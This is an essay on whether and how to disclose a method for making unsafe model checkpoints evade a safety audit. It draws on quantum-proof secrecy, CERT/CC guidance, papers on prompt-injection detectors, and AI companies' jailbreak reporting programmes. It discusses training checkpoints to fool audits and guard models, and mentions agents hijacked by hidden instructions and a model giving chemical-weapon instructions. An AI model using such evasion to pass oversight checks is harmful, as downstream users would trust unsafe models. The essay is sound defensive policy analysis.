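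The proof covers only point addition, the part of the attack that accounts for most of the computation. The full attack performs 28 point additions, each with some table lookups. For the version with fewer qubits, the proven limit is 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition, and the lookups add about 197,000. Multiplying the total by 28 gives about 81 million, which is consistent with the claim of at most 90 million. Readers have to accept this last step from earlier published research, and the estimate of physical qubits depends on assumptions about future hardware.

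*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography firm Symbolic Software, objects more broadly that when researchers publish only a proof, others can check just the one statement the researchers chose to prove. If they published the circuit, others could look for mistakes, improve it or find a more efficient design. The firm nevertheless advised its clients to design new systems to resist quantum attacks, because preparing too early takes some engineering work while preparing too late could expose their secrets permanently. A platform could reason similarly about an unconfirmed report that its audit can be evaded, since it would lose little by no longer treating a pass as a guarantee.

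### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, claiming a better circuit than either of Google's, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification code accepted the proof.

No such circuit existed. Trail of Bits had found flaws in the program that checked the secret circuit. One flaw let a crafted input hide its Toffoli gates from the counter, and another let the circuit perform steps that a real quantum computer can't. The company's actual design used almost 6 million Toffoli gates and would not have run on a quantum computer. The cryptography behind the proof correctly showed that the program had finished without an error, but the program didn't properly check the circuit.

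Google patched the program, and in a revision dated 15 April, Babbush and colleagues noted that the new version fixed a bug that had allowed false proofs. They explain that the hashes of the circuits also changed between versions because they had begun to hash the circuit files directly. They say the circuits were the same and readers could still check the old hashes with the old code. Trail of Bits says the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims.

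For about two weeks, then, a verified proof was weaker evidence than it appeared. Trail of Bits argues that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who write the checking code. It could find the flaws only because Google had published that code with good documentation. It also says a proof can show people that they need to act, but that the details must still eventually be released.

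### The secret lasted two months

In early June 2026, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits with almost the same resource requirements. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes the design in full. He also released the code and tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs. He cited reproducibility as his reason for publishing everything and left the arguments for secrecy to others. The table compares his low-qubit version with Google's and with the forgery.

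| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, secret | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Trail of Bits, as stated in the forged proof | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, public | 1,192 | 2.4 million |

Gidney confirmed the match on his blog and congratulated Schrottenloher. The team had not expected the secret to last the year, because it had published the main technique some months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher had read the earlier work and combined the ideas. His exact construction differs, but Gidney says the key ideas are the same.

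Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly" and gives three further reasons why such secrets don't last or aren't worth keeping. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and he says Google's paper led directly to a public competition. Knowing that a solution exists can also make it much easier to find. Finally, the announcement shows whom a criminal or a government could threaten to get the details.

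*ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to shrink the same type of circuit. By September, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) were reporting circuits from the competition in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, with resource counts below the limits Google had stated for its low-gate version. They caution that the comparison is not strict because the teams count resources differently and offer different evidence of correctness.

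Gidney's conclusion may be too general. The secret was unusually easy to reconstruct because the team had already published the main part of it, and the problem attracted unusual attention because so much money depends on it. A way to evade a little-known checkpoint audit would probably interest fewer people. Still, when a detection paper reports a successful evasion, attackers learn that evasion is possible. An author who withholds the method should expect this to delay skilled people for only a limited time, perhaps a short one.

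### Why a model's behaviour is harder to prove

An author could in principle use the same technique for an unsafe checkpoint. The secret input would be the checkpoint's weights, and the statement to prove would be that the checkpoint passes the audit, still works properly and gives unsafe answers. Passing the audit is suited to such a proof because the audit's score is calculated from the weights and activations, but it is much harder to prove that the answers are unsafe.

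A program can compute the one correct answer to any point addition, but no program can compute whether an answer to a harmful question is unsafe. It can only use a guard model's classification, so the cryptographic proof would show that a particular guard had classified the answers as unsafe, even if some of those classifications were wrong.

The author could also exploit the guard's mistakes deliberately. Someone who wanted credit for an evasion could train a checkpoint to write meaningless text that the guard happened to flag, and readers could not check the text. Trail of Bits forged its proof in a similar way, by preparing a secret input that exploited flaws in Google's checking program. Google could fix that program by changing a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to remove every error from a guard model.

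Choosing the tests is another difficulty. Google could generate test points at random, and no point is more important than another, but harmful prompts come from lists that people have written, and a model's results can depend heavily on which list an author uses. The author could borrow part of Google's method by publishing the hash of the checkpoint and using it to select prompts from a public benchmark. This would make it much harder to choose convenient prompts, but the author would need many more than 20 to rule out private retries.

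The proof would also require a lot of computation. Google's already did, for a run of several billion processor steps. As a common rule of thumb, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it generates. For Hurtado's checkpoint, with 1.5 billion parameters, 20 answers of 256 tokens would take about 15 trillion operations. The guard, which has 8 billion parameters, would then have to process all 20 answers. Specialised proof systems might reduce the computation needed, but a proof for a much larger model would be harder still.

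Confidential replication is more practical for most detection papers. A reviewer with no stake in the result could receive the checkpoint, select 300 prompts using its hash, run the guard and read a sample of the answers. If all 300 answers were unsafe, the lower bound on the unsafe rate would be 99%. The reviewer could also publish the rates by category and say whether the answers were specific enough to be useful, which neither the guard's labels nor a zero-knowledge proof would show. Hurtado's readers need a reviewer less, because they can test a checkpoint made from his recipe. Readers can't do this when an author withholds both the recipe and the weights.

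## Who should be told when no vendor's users are exposed?

A confidential reviewer receives unpublished material to check it, but other people might need a private warning so they can act on it. Hurtado doesn't mention sending any such warning before he published. He sees no duty of coordinated disclosure because, he reasons, attackers alter weights they already control, and the attack defeats a class of defence without endangering the users of any company's model. His premises are largely true, but they don't show that a private warning would have been useless.

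### One argument, three questions

Because the attackers own the weights, the attack involves no unauthorised access. But people have little reason to evade an audit if they mean to keep the checkpoint to themselves. They evade it so that somebody else will accept the checkpoint, and the audit is meant to protect the people who use the checkpoint next.

The premise about a class of defence is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. If the evasion works only on Hurtado's audit, the audit's sole maintainer already knows about it. If it works on a class of detectors, the people who built the others may want to know. He took his weight measurement from Zhong and Raghunathan's work, and his refusal gap resembles the separation that Google's AMS scanner measures. He also cites two 2026 papers on closely related measurements, one by Coslett and one by Xu and Sheng, and says both left detection-aware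 evasion as an open question. His experiment shows that the weight measurement can miss a checkpoint trained to evade it. He gives no result for AMS on that checkpoint, so the AMS maintainers would have to test it themselves.

The argument combines three questions: whose product has the flaw, who can act on it, and whom it could harm. Combining them usually causes no problems when someone finds an ordinary software flaw.

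| | Flaw in an office router | Evasion of a checkpoint audit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work has the flaw? | The manufacturer's | The audit author's |
| Who can act? | The manufacturer, then the offices that install its patch | Repositories, authors of similar detectors, publishers of the original models, companies choosing a model |
| Whom could it harm? | The offices that use the router | People who use an unsafe checkpoint because it passed |

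A researcher who finds a flaw in a router can report it to the manufacturer alone, but no single message would reach everyone who could act when an audit is evaded. Hurtado reasonably concludes that no vendor's product is flawed in the audit case, but that doesn't settle whether a repository could make use of a warning.

CERT/CC describes disclosure more broadly, as a process in which the finder keeps asking what to do about the flaw and whom else to tell until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. The finder normally tells the vendor first, but a finder without a vendor still has to ask whom to tell. CERT/CC's principles also include harm reduction, which it explains as helping defenders to act while giving attackers as little new advantage as possible. By that standard, an author should decide whom to tell based on what each recipient could do with the information.

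Hurtado's claim that he has no duty is easier to defend. CERT/CC says in *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that it knows of no requirement that finders report flaws to the affected vendors. It accepts that going public can be a valid choice and adds that finders should ideally explain their reasons, as Hurtado did. But on this view, someone who jailbreaks a hosted model has no strict duty either. The two cases differ mainly in how much good a private notice would do.

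### What each recipient could do

Repositories are the obvious candidates, since Hurtado wrote his audit for the operators of platforms and registries. Some already screen uploads for a different danger, files that run malicious code when loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners of this kind. A repository considering a checkpoint audit could respond to a warning by using the result to prompt manual review and not showing users a "passed" label.

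A repository could do more about the other weakness Hurtado found, the false reference, which he ranks as the more severe failure because it requires no training. The repository can act immediately by refusing references that uploaders supply, and the publishers of the original models can help by signing their files. In his disclosure statement, Hurtado discusses only the trained evasion, which nobody knows how to fix, so his argument about notice leaves out the problem that other people could have started fixing.

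Developers of related detectors could test their own tools, add a caveat to the documentation and warn the users they know about. They are also the most likely to find a fix. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading model files safely, found weaknesses in two scanners for malicious files and disclosed them to the scanners' developers. Among the detectors related to Hurtado's, AMS is the closest to a product with a vendor, since Google announced it as a tool for checking models before production. If the evasion also defeated AMS, Hurtado would have a company to notify and possibly users to protect, and the main reason for skipping private notice would no longer hold.

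The publisher of the original model can't change the altered copies. It could mainly sign its files and advise customers to download models from the original source.

Notifying a publisher can also have legal consequences. Hurtado trained his evasive checkpoint from a Qwen model, published by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) summarises the Chinese rules in force since September 2021. Vendors must report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish the details before a fix is available, or share them with overseas organisations other than the vendor. If a finding had no fix, such a ban would have no end date. An altered copy that passes somebody else's audit is probably not a vulnerability in Alibaba's product, and whether the rules bind a researcher abroad is a separate question. But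 an author who writes to a Chinese publisher should describe the finding precisely and assume that the ministry may see the message.

Companies that build products on downloaded models have the most to lose, and they can protect themselves by testing a checkpoint with harmful requests before they use it. A repository's operators may know which accounts downloaded a file, but a researcher normally doesn't and so can't notify these companies privately. The companies have to learn of the problem from a public warning.

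A coordinator can't repair the audit either, but it could find the right contact at a large company, pass a message to several detector authors at once, or handle the correspondence for a researcher who has no time. It might also know of an organisation that uses the method.

### CERT/CC's advice on missing vendors

CERT/CC's troubleshooting guide covers 21 common problems, and none of them is a flaw that has no vendor. Several describe vendors who are absent in practice:

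- **The finder cannot reach the vendor.** The finder may publish alone or ask a coordinator to keep trying. Vendors who are hard to reach often become easier to reach after somebody publishes a flaw or two without them.
- **The vendor declines to act.** Once the vendor has reviewed the report and said it will do nothing, the finder's implied obligation to it is over. The finder can again publish or bring in a coordinator.
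- **The vendor stops answering.** CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive after at least two weeks of silence despite repeated messages, provided that an agreed embargo date has passed or, if there was no date, that six weeks have gone by since its last reply. A finder who then publishes should send the vendor a copy a few days ahead.
- **Nobody knows who the affected vendors are.** If many people may be using their products, this favours a short embargo and more publicity. Publication may take those vendors by surprise, but it also helps to identify them.

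When an audit has been evaded and there is no vendor, two of these problems occur together. No repair is on the way, just as when a vendor declines to act, so the finder has nothing to wait for. Publicity may also be the only way to reach the people affected, as it may be when the vendors are unknown. CERT/CC's advice therefore supports Hurtado's decision to publish without an embargo.

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* recommends sending a draft of the advisory before publication, even to a vendor that has stopped answering. The same reasoning presumably favors sending a draft to a detector's author who has never been contacted, rather than telling nobody beforehand. A researcher also needn't worry much about choosing a slightly wrong recipient, because the troubleshooting guide tells vendors to treat misdirected reports as useful and to pass them on where they can.

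None of this advice determines how much technical detail to publish. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC warns that knowledge of a flaw can increase attackers' advantage if deployers have no way to remedy it. That is a reason for caution about publishing the evasion steps, even when the warning itself should go out at once. After nearly three decades of coordinating disclosures, CERT/CC wrote that many of these questions have no single right answer.

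### What five papers from 2026 did

Researchers who test AI detectors have made very different decisions about notice. Three papers from 2026 tested detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in text it will read: *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob), *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas) and *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues). *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) examined whether models' refusals of dangerous biology questions are stable. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built a scanner for malicious model files and ran it on public repositories.

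| Paper | Whom the authors told privately | Their terms or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Heimann and colleagues | None of the vendors of eleven detectors | The fault lay in no single product, and no patch could close the gap within a disclosure window |
| Biswas | Nobody; he treated publication as the notice | The detectors were public, and the weaknesses resembled ones already in the literature |
| Zendel and colleagues | The providers of every model tested, four browser-agent vendors and two detector vendors | A 90-day embargo, longer where a fix is under way, with a defence included in each notice |
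| DeLeeuw | Mentions nobody | The results describe behaviour that anyone can observe; a new exploitable mechanism should go to the developer first |
| Ali and Case | Hugging Face and Amazon's cloud company, AWS | Each was hosting part of a real attack |

The three prompt-injection papers tested one detector in common, a classifier published by Protect AI. Zendel and colleagues notified the company privately, Heimann and colleagues chose not to, and Biswas left it to learn of his results from the publication. The weaknesses they found were not identical, but the researchers seem to have acted differently mostly because they held different views about notifying vendors. Heimann and colleagues also report that the classifier's repository is archived. This makes a new version less likely, but people who still use the classifier would benefit from a warning.

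Heimann and colleagues' reasons are the closest to Hurtado's. They say the finding is a class of attack that none of the eleven detectors recognises, and that the models and the attack vocabulary were already public. If no patch is possible within the usual embargo period, there is little point in keeping the finding secret until it ends. But this is only an argument against an embargo. The vendors could have told customers about the limitation, and Heimann and colleagues had advice for those customers. They measured an alternative kind of detector and recommended that a detector alert a human lawyer instead of automatically blocking a contract review. This advice is public, but a customer who relies on a vendor's documentation may never see the paper.

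Exempting class-wide findings from notice is also risky. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an essay on what happens to recorded security flaws, argues that organisations sort findings by the cost of fixing them. The ones they leave unfixed tend to be architectural, meaning that they follow from the basic design of a system. If researchers notify vendors only of flaws that a quick patch can close, vendors will learn about the lasting ones from the press. Private notice of those flaws is still useful because a vendor that can't redesign a product in 90 days can at least stop advertising a protection the product doesn't provide.

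Biswas's approach has the advantage of treating everyone equally. His main advice to people who operate detectors is not to read a low score as a guarantee of safety once attacks have changed. He couldn't have listed all those people, so a public warning suited them better than letters to vendors. Publication is a less reliable way to reach the maintainers, who may not read every paper that tests their work. He could have emailed the two vendors on the day of release without delaying it.

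Heimann et al. and Biswas both say their work exposes little that was not already public. Hurtado can't make that argument, because he presents his evasion as new. His case for skipping private notice is stronger in another respect, because they tested other people's products and he tested his own.

DeLeeuw distinguishes observable behaviour from exploitable mechanisms. He published weaknesses that anyone could see by using a model normally, reasoning that a private report would add little. If further work revealed a new way to disable refusals, he would tell the model's developer before publishing. Hurtado's evasion is an exploitable mechanism, but under DeLeeuw's rule the notice would go to the model's developer, who can't repair somebody else's audit. Even in DeLeeuw's own study, all five models were open-weight, so a developer could change the next release but not the copies people already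 had.

Zendel and colleagues show that private notice is possible even when a finding covers many products. They had a defence to send, which recipients could adopt without waiting for a new model. The paper describes the attack in enough detail for readers to interpret the measurements and prints the defence in full, so other defenders can use it immediately. The complete attack materials stay private until the embargo ends, when researchers can request them. The public can therefore be warned before the vendors finish their repairs.

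Ali and Case reported to companies that could take down what they had found. They sent every real malware sample to Hugging Face's security team and told AWS about a server that one of the samples contacted. Hugging Face removed that model within two days, and AWS acted on the server. Neither company had written the malware, so a rule of reporting only to the maker of the faulty product would have led to no report. Their ethics statement doesn't mention the makers of existing scanners, which missed some of the malicious models. The evasions used in the tests were already in the literature, so those makers could already have learned of them.

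### The same evasion, found twice

The value of an embargo depends mostly on whether anyone relies on the detector. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make unsafe checkpoints pass an audit that has so far appeared only in a paper. The researcher considers telling a few people privately and publishing 45 days later.

During those 45 days, no platform repairs anything, because none runs the audit. The embargo doesn't hinder attackers either, because they gain nothing by passing a test that nobody uses. The main risk of waiting is that a repository might adopt the audit in the meantime because of its published error rates. If the researcher publishes at once, the repository's engineers can read about the weakness before they decide. An embargo here therefore does more harm than good, though probably not much more.

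Now suppose that the researcher finds the same evasion a year later, when a large repository runs the audit on 10,000 uploads a month and labels those that clear it "passed". Publishing the recipe would lead people to upload 20 unsafe checkpoints a month that evade the audit. The repository could catch them by replacing the label with a direct test of each upload's answers, but the change would take 15 days. If the repository were told on the day of publication, about 10 unsafe checkpoints would get the label before the new test was ready, whereas telling it 15 days before publication would prevent this.

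Waiting to warn the public can also do harm. Suppose a few attackers have already found the evasion and use it twice a month on smaller platforms that run the same audit. The researcher doesn't know about these platforms and so can't notify them privately. They will keep trusting the audit until there is a public warning.

If publication causes *a* evasive uploads a day at the repository, the repository needs *F* days to prepare, and it receives *T* days' notice, the notice prevents *a* × min(*T*, *F*) unsafe passes. If *b* evasive uploads a day already reach the other platforms, the delay adds *b* × *T* unsafe passes there. With *a* = 20/30, *F* = 15 and *b* = 2/30, the results are:

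| Private notice before publication | Unsafe passes prevented at the repository | Unsafe passes added elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 days | 10 | 1 |
| 45 days | 10 | 3 |
| 90 days | 10 | 6 |

In this example, the best embargo lasts the 15 days the repository needs to prepare. A longer one would protect nobody else at the repository and would keep everyone outside it uninformed for longer. The numbers are invented, and if more attackers were already using the evasion, even 15 days could be too long. The calculation also assumes that the repository uses its notice to prepare. If it couldn't prepare at all, the same 20 uploads a month would begin whenever the recipe came out, and an embargo would only postpone them.

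Much of the need for an embargo comes from the recipe. A researcher who publishes a general warning immediately and gives the recipe only to the repository would cause fewer than 20 evasive uploads a month, because attackers would have to work out the method themselves. This would also warn the smaller platforms on the first day. Google's quantum researchers did something similar when they published the computing resources an attack would need but kept the circuits secret.

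Something like the second case has already happened with scanners for malicious model files. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reported weaknesses in deployed scanners. Its authors told the affected vendors before publication and received acknowledgements and bug bounties. They restricted the malicious samples to authorised scanning services and planned controlled access for the rest of the attack material. The standard procedure mostly worked because these vendors had products they could update.

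*P2Patch* (2026), a system for repairing software flaws, is an even simpler case. Its authors found nine unfixed flaws in eight software projects, reported each through the project's security channel, and are withholding the working exploits until fixes are available. They publicly describe only the type of weakness and the overall results. Each project has maintainers who can write a fix, so the exploits need not stay secret indefinitely. If a paper on an unrepaired audit promised to release the recipe "after a fix", the recipe might never be released, because a fix might never come.

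There is little evidence on what embargoes achieve, even for ordinary software. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) assembled dates from public records for thousands of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. None of the records showed when a vendor was told about a flaw or when it acknowledged the report, so they can't be used to calculate how quickly vendors responded. Only 15.7% of the vulnerabilities had dates for both exploitation and a patch. Researchers therefore set embargoes of 45 or 90 days largely by convention and experience.

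Private notice may also achieve little if the recipient has to wait for someone else to fix the problem. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites research in which more than half of software vulnerabilities stayed open to attack for over 30 days after the first report. It adds that users of the affected software were little inclined to act before a patch appeared, even when they knew of the risk. If repositories behave the same way, a warning that an audit can fail should give them a specific step to take, such as removing the "passed" label.

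### Telling people without waiting for them

A courtesy notice tells someone about a finding before publication, usually by a few days, without asking them to agree to anything. The recipient can't postpone the publication date. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a study of isolated environments for running AI-written code, planned such a notice for one sandbox's maintainers. Its authors saw no need for an embargo because they had shown that a sensitive function was reachable but had not built a working exploit. They intended to add the maintainers' response to the paper. Hurtado did build a working attack, so he would have needed a different reason to skip the embargo, and the lack of a fix is a good one.

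The best reason to send a courtesy notice is that it tests the claim that nobody is exposed. Hurtado's argument depends on a fact about other people's systems that he couldn't have known for certain. A company may have built a published measurement into an internal tool without telling the researcher, since it doesn't have to. If he had asked the people who run the large repositories and develop related detectors whether they relied on these methods, a yes would have changed the right course of action, and silence would have made his claim somewhat more credible. An author who asks can also report who was asked and what they answered, which readers would find more persuasive than an assertion.

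Notifying the developers of AMS can also improve the paper. They might know that a different setting catches the evasive checkpoint, or that the author ran the tool incorrectly. They could also prepare a statement for their users and publish it on the same day as the paper. If they do neither, the author has lost very little.

Disclosure should take only modest effort for a detection paper. Hurtado might have written to about ten recipients: two or three repositories, the researchers behind four related methods, and the publishers of the three main model families. Larger disclosures take much more work. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes an attempt to notify the operators of many online services that exposed users' personal data. For 165 of the services, the researchers had to use any public contact they could find, and for 27 they found none. They telephoned some of the operators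 that had ignored their emails, and one call took about 15 minutes and involved two members of staff. They concluded that disclosure takes a lot of work and that recipients often neither acknowledge the report nor fix the problem, but they estimate that the resulting repairs reduced the risk for at least 120 million users. Disclosure can therefore be worthwhile despite a low response rate if a few of the recipients serve most of the users.

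The main objection to a courtesy notice is that it makes everyone else wait. While Google and Hugging Face read a draft, a small repository or an independent developer may be relying on the same kind of test without knowing it can fail. Early notice usually goes to those who are easiest to find, and they already have the largest security teams. CERT/CC recognises the same unfairness when only some affected vendors get advance notice, and says the goal should be to give all of them as much information as possible, as soon as possible. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a leak would leave the chosen recipients with less time than they expected.

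This objection is serious for a 90-day delay but weak for a five-day one. In the example with a large repository, five days' notice prevented about ten times as many unsafe passes as it added elsewhere. If nobody relies on the audit, a five-day delay does almost no harm. An author can often avoid even that delay by sending the notice while still editing the paper. Courtesy notices should also follow CERT/CC's rule for embargoes, which is to tell everyone immediately if there is evidence that attackers are already using the evasion.

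Authors should be more careful about what they put in the notice. A description of the failure and a publication date are enough for a first message, and a detector's author who needs the evasion recipe can ask for it. Hurtado was about to publish his recipe anyway, so he could have attached the finished paper.

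## Which reporting channels would accept such a finding?

An author can send a courtesy notice by email, but a formal reporting channel has advantages. The people who run it may acknowledge the report, record its date, pass the finding on to others or promise not to sue the finder. They also set a scope, a list of what they will consider, and sometimes restrict what the finder may publish. Companies mostly write their scopes for faults in their own products, so they would probably reject a report on how to evade a detector that exists only in a paper. Organisations that take reports about anyone's systems are more likely to accept it, though they can rarely make anyone act.

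### What companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from lists of products in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's reporting policy in its security.txt file (a standard place on a website for security contacts), on bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 companies (36%). About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% had a policy for unpaid reports. The remaining 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

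Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies, though the others might still accept reports of them. The company behind the code editor Cursor, for example, had fixed a flaw that let hidden instructions take over its AI agent, although its policy didn't mention AI. Model providers were the best prepared, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, which seem likely to use a checkpoint audit, 68% had no channel.

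Piao and colleagues then counted how often these policies explicitly accepted or excluded each kind of AI flaw. Some of their results were:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
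| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports that someone can reach data or functions they shouldn't, which security teams also look for in ordinary software. They are much less willing to accept reports about what a model writes. An evaded audit most resembles an adversarial example, since the altered checkpoint is an input designed to make a test give the wrong result. Four policies accept adversarial examples and one excludes them, but these numbers are small, and the policies cover the companies' own systems.

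Eight companies excluded flaws without a demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, five wanted results they could reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Hurtado's finding would meet the demand for reproducibility because he published the recipe. It would be harder to accept on impact, since no platform was known to be using his audit, and on patching, since nobody has a fix.

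These policies date from about August 2025, and companies revise them often. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and 2025, so a finder should read the current terms before sending anything.

### Repositories and sellers of detectors

Reporting an evasion is easier when a company sells the detector. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* lists its Model Scanner among the products outsiders may test, and the company treats research that follows the policy as authorised. Someone who evaded the scanner would therefore know whom to contact and have some legal reassurance.

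Hugging Face would probably have been the most useful company for Hurtado to reach. Piao and colleagues count it among nine "active supporters", which encourage reports of AI flaws and explain what they want to receive. Hugging Face tells researchers that its list of categories is not exhaustive and that it watches for new kinds of threat. Its security team also responded quickly when Ali and Case reported malicious files.

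However, Ali and Case could point to particular files on Hugging Face's servers. Hurtado uploaded no evasive checkpoint, so there was no file to remove, and the weakness he found was in a test that Hugging Face wasn't known to run. Its staff could reasonably read his report, keep it in case they later consider such an audit, and decline to call it a vulnerability. That would still be a good outcome, because he mainly needed to warn them.

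### Programmes at the large AI companies

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how the companies with the most capable models treat reports of jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Both have reported flaws to these companies and are dissatisfied with the experience.

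Only OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Each runs a bounty for jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the company grades their submissions by unpublished criteria. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

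These NDAs can keep a finding secret indefinitely, whereas an embargo ends on a date that both sides know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a jailbreak before the company blocks it, but they object that the NDAs continue after it is blocked. They also find it unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness.

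Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreaks that obtain help with hacking from its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Finders can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly cut off access to the model within days of its launch. They would like Anthropic to open a similar channel for jailbreaks that obtain help with weapons.

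None of these programmes is meant for reports of how to evade someone else's audit, particularly an evasion that Hurtado demonstrated on an altered Qwen model. Authors should be careful about submitting to them, because OpenAI's NDA covers findings and communications. An author who joined its bounty to report an evaded detector might lose the right to publish the result, even if OpenAI rejected the report.

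Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team about problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automatic reply.

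Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from its policy: a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and a complete fix may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried the buttons, which let them flag a bad answer but not describe the method that had produced it.

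Google accepts some reports about attacks on its models. Longpre and colleagues found that its AI vulnerability programme covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, while reports about harmful content go elsewhere.

Google's argument about a user's own session wouldn't apply to an evaded audit, because that puts other people at risk. The argument about infeasible fixes does apply, but it is a better reason to withhold bounties than to leave reports unread.

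OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI itself finds in third-party products and open-source code, not findings that others report to it. A security engineer reviews each report, and OpenAI then contacts the vendor or maintainer privately. The policy sets no fixed date for publication. OpenAI may publish without permission in some cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or when trying to notify anyone would be futile.

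OpenAI's policy would give its staff some guidance if they found a way past someone else's audit software. If there were no vendor to notify, they might treat private notice as futile, although OpenAI's examples of futility are recipients who can't be reached or don't respond. The policy wouldn't help an outsider with the same finding, because it doesn't cover reports sent to OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to share jailbreaks and countermeasures through it, and to publish how much they use it. An outside researcher would probably need a member to pass on a finding. The agreement might then help model developers, but many of the people who could act on an evaded audit work at repositories or build detectors.

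### Organisations that accept reports about any system

Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems. Four belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and cover only those companies' systems, while the other eight accept reports about anyone's systems. Of the twelve, three let the reporter stay anonymous, nine provide a way to make a finding public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The nine include security forms at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are separate from the weapons bounties, so a company may allow publication through one channel and forbid it through another.

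The table applies the survey to an evasion like Hurtado's. An incident has already caused harm or broken a policy, while a hazard could lead to an incident.

| Channel | What it accepts | Would an evaded audit fit? | Coordinates with others? | Route to publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Probably, at its discretion | Yes | Yes |
| CISA's incident form | Security incidents | Only after a real attack | Yes | No |
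| MITRE ATLAS, on attacks against AI systems | Incidents | Only after a real attack | Yes | No |
| AVID, a public database of AI failures | Vulnerabilities, hazards | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty platform | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | Possibly, but it works with affected vendors | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All three | Mainly after press coverage | No | Yes |
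| AIAAIC, a repository of AI controversies | All three | Possibly | No | Yes |
| OECD reporting framework | All three | Not yet, as it has no public form | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in the last column means only that the organisation offers no route of its own. The finder can still publish a paper.

AVID and CERT/CC look like the best matches. An AVID entry would put the weakness on public record, where someone considering the audit might find it. CERT/CC could contact several repositories and detector authors privately before publication.

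CERT/CC has previously handled a flaw that had no particular vendor. In March 2020, it published a vulnerability note warning that an attacker who can influence the inputs to a neural network classifier can make it misclassify them. CERT/CC described the flaw as a weakness in the algorithm. The note concerned no specific product, so CERT/CC notified and listed no vendors. It knew of no practical solution, so it recommended training and testing models against known attacks and surrounding them with other defences.

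The note shows that CERT/CC can issue a warning without a vendor or a complete fix, but it is a weak precedent for Hurtado. The method it covered was in use throughout the industry, and researchers had been publishing attacks on it for years. The note doesn't credit an outside finder with a new report. A new way to evade an audit that nobody was known to run might seem much less urgent.

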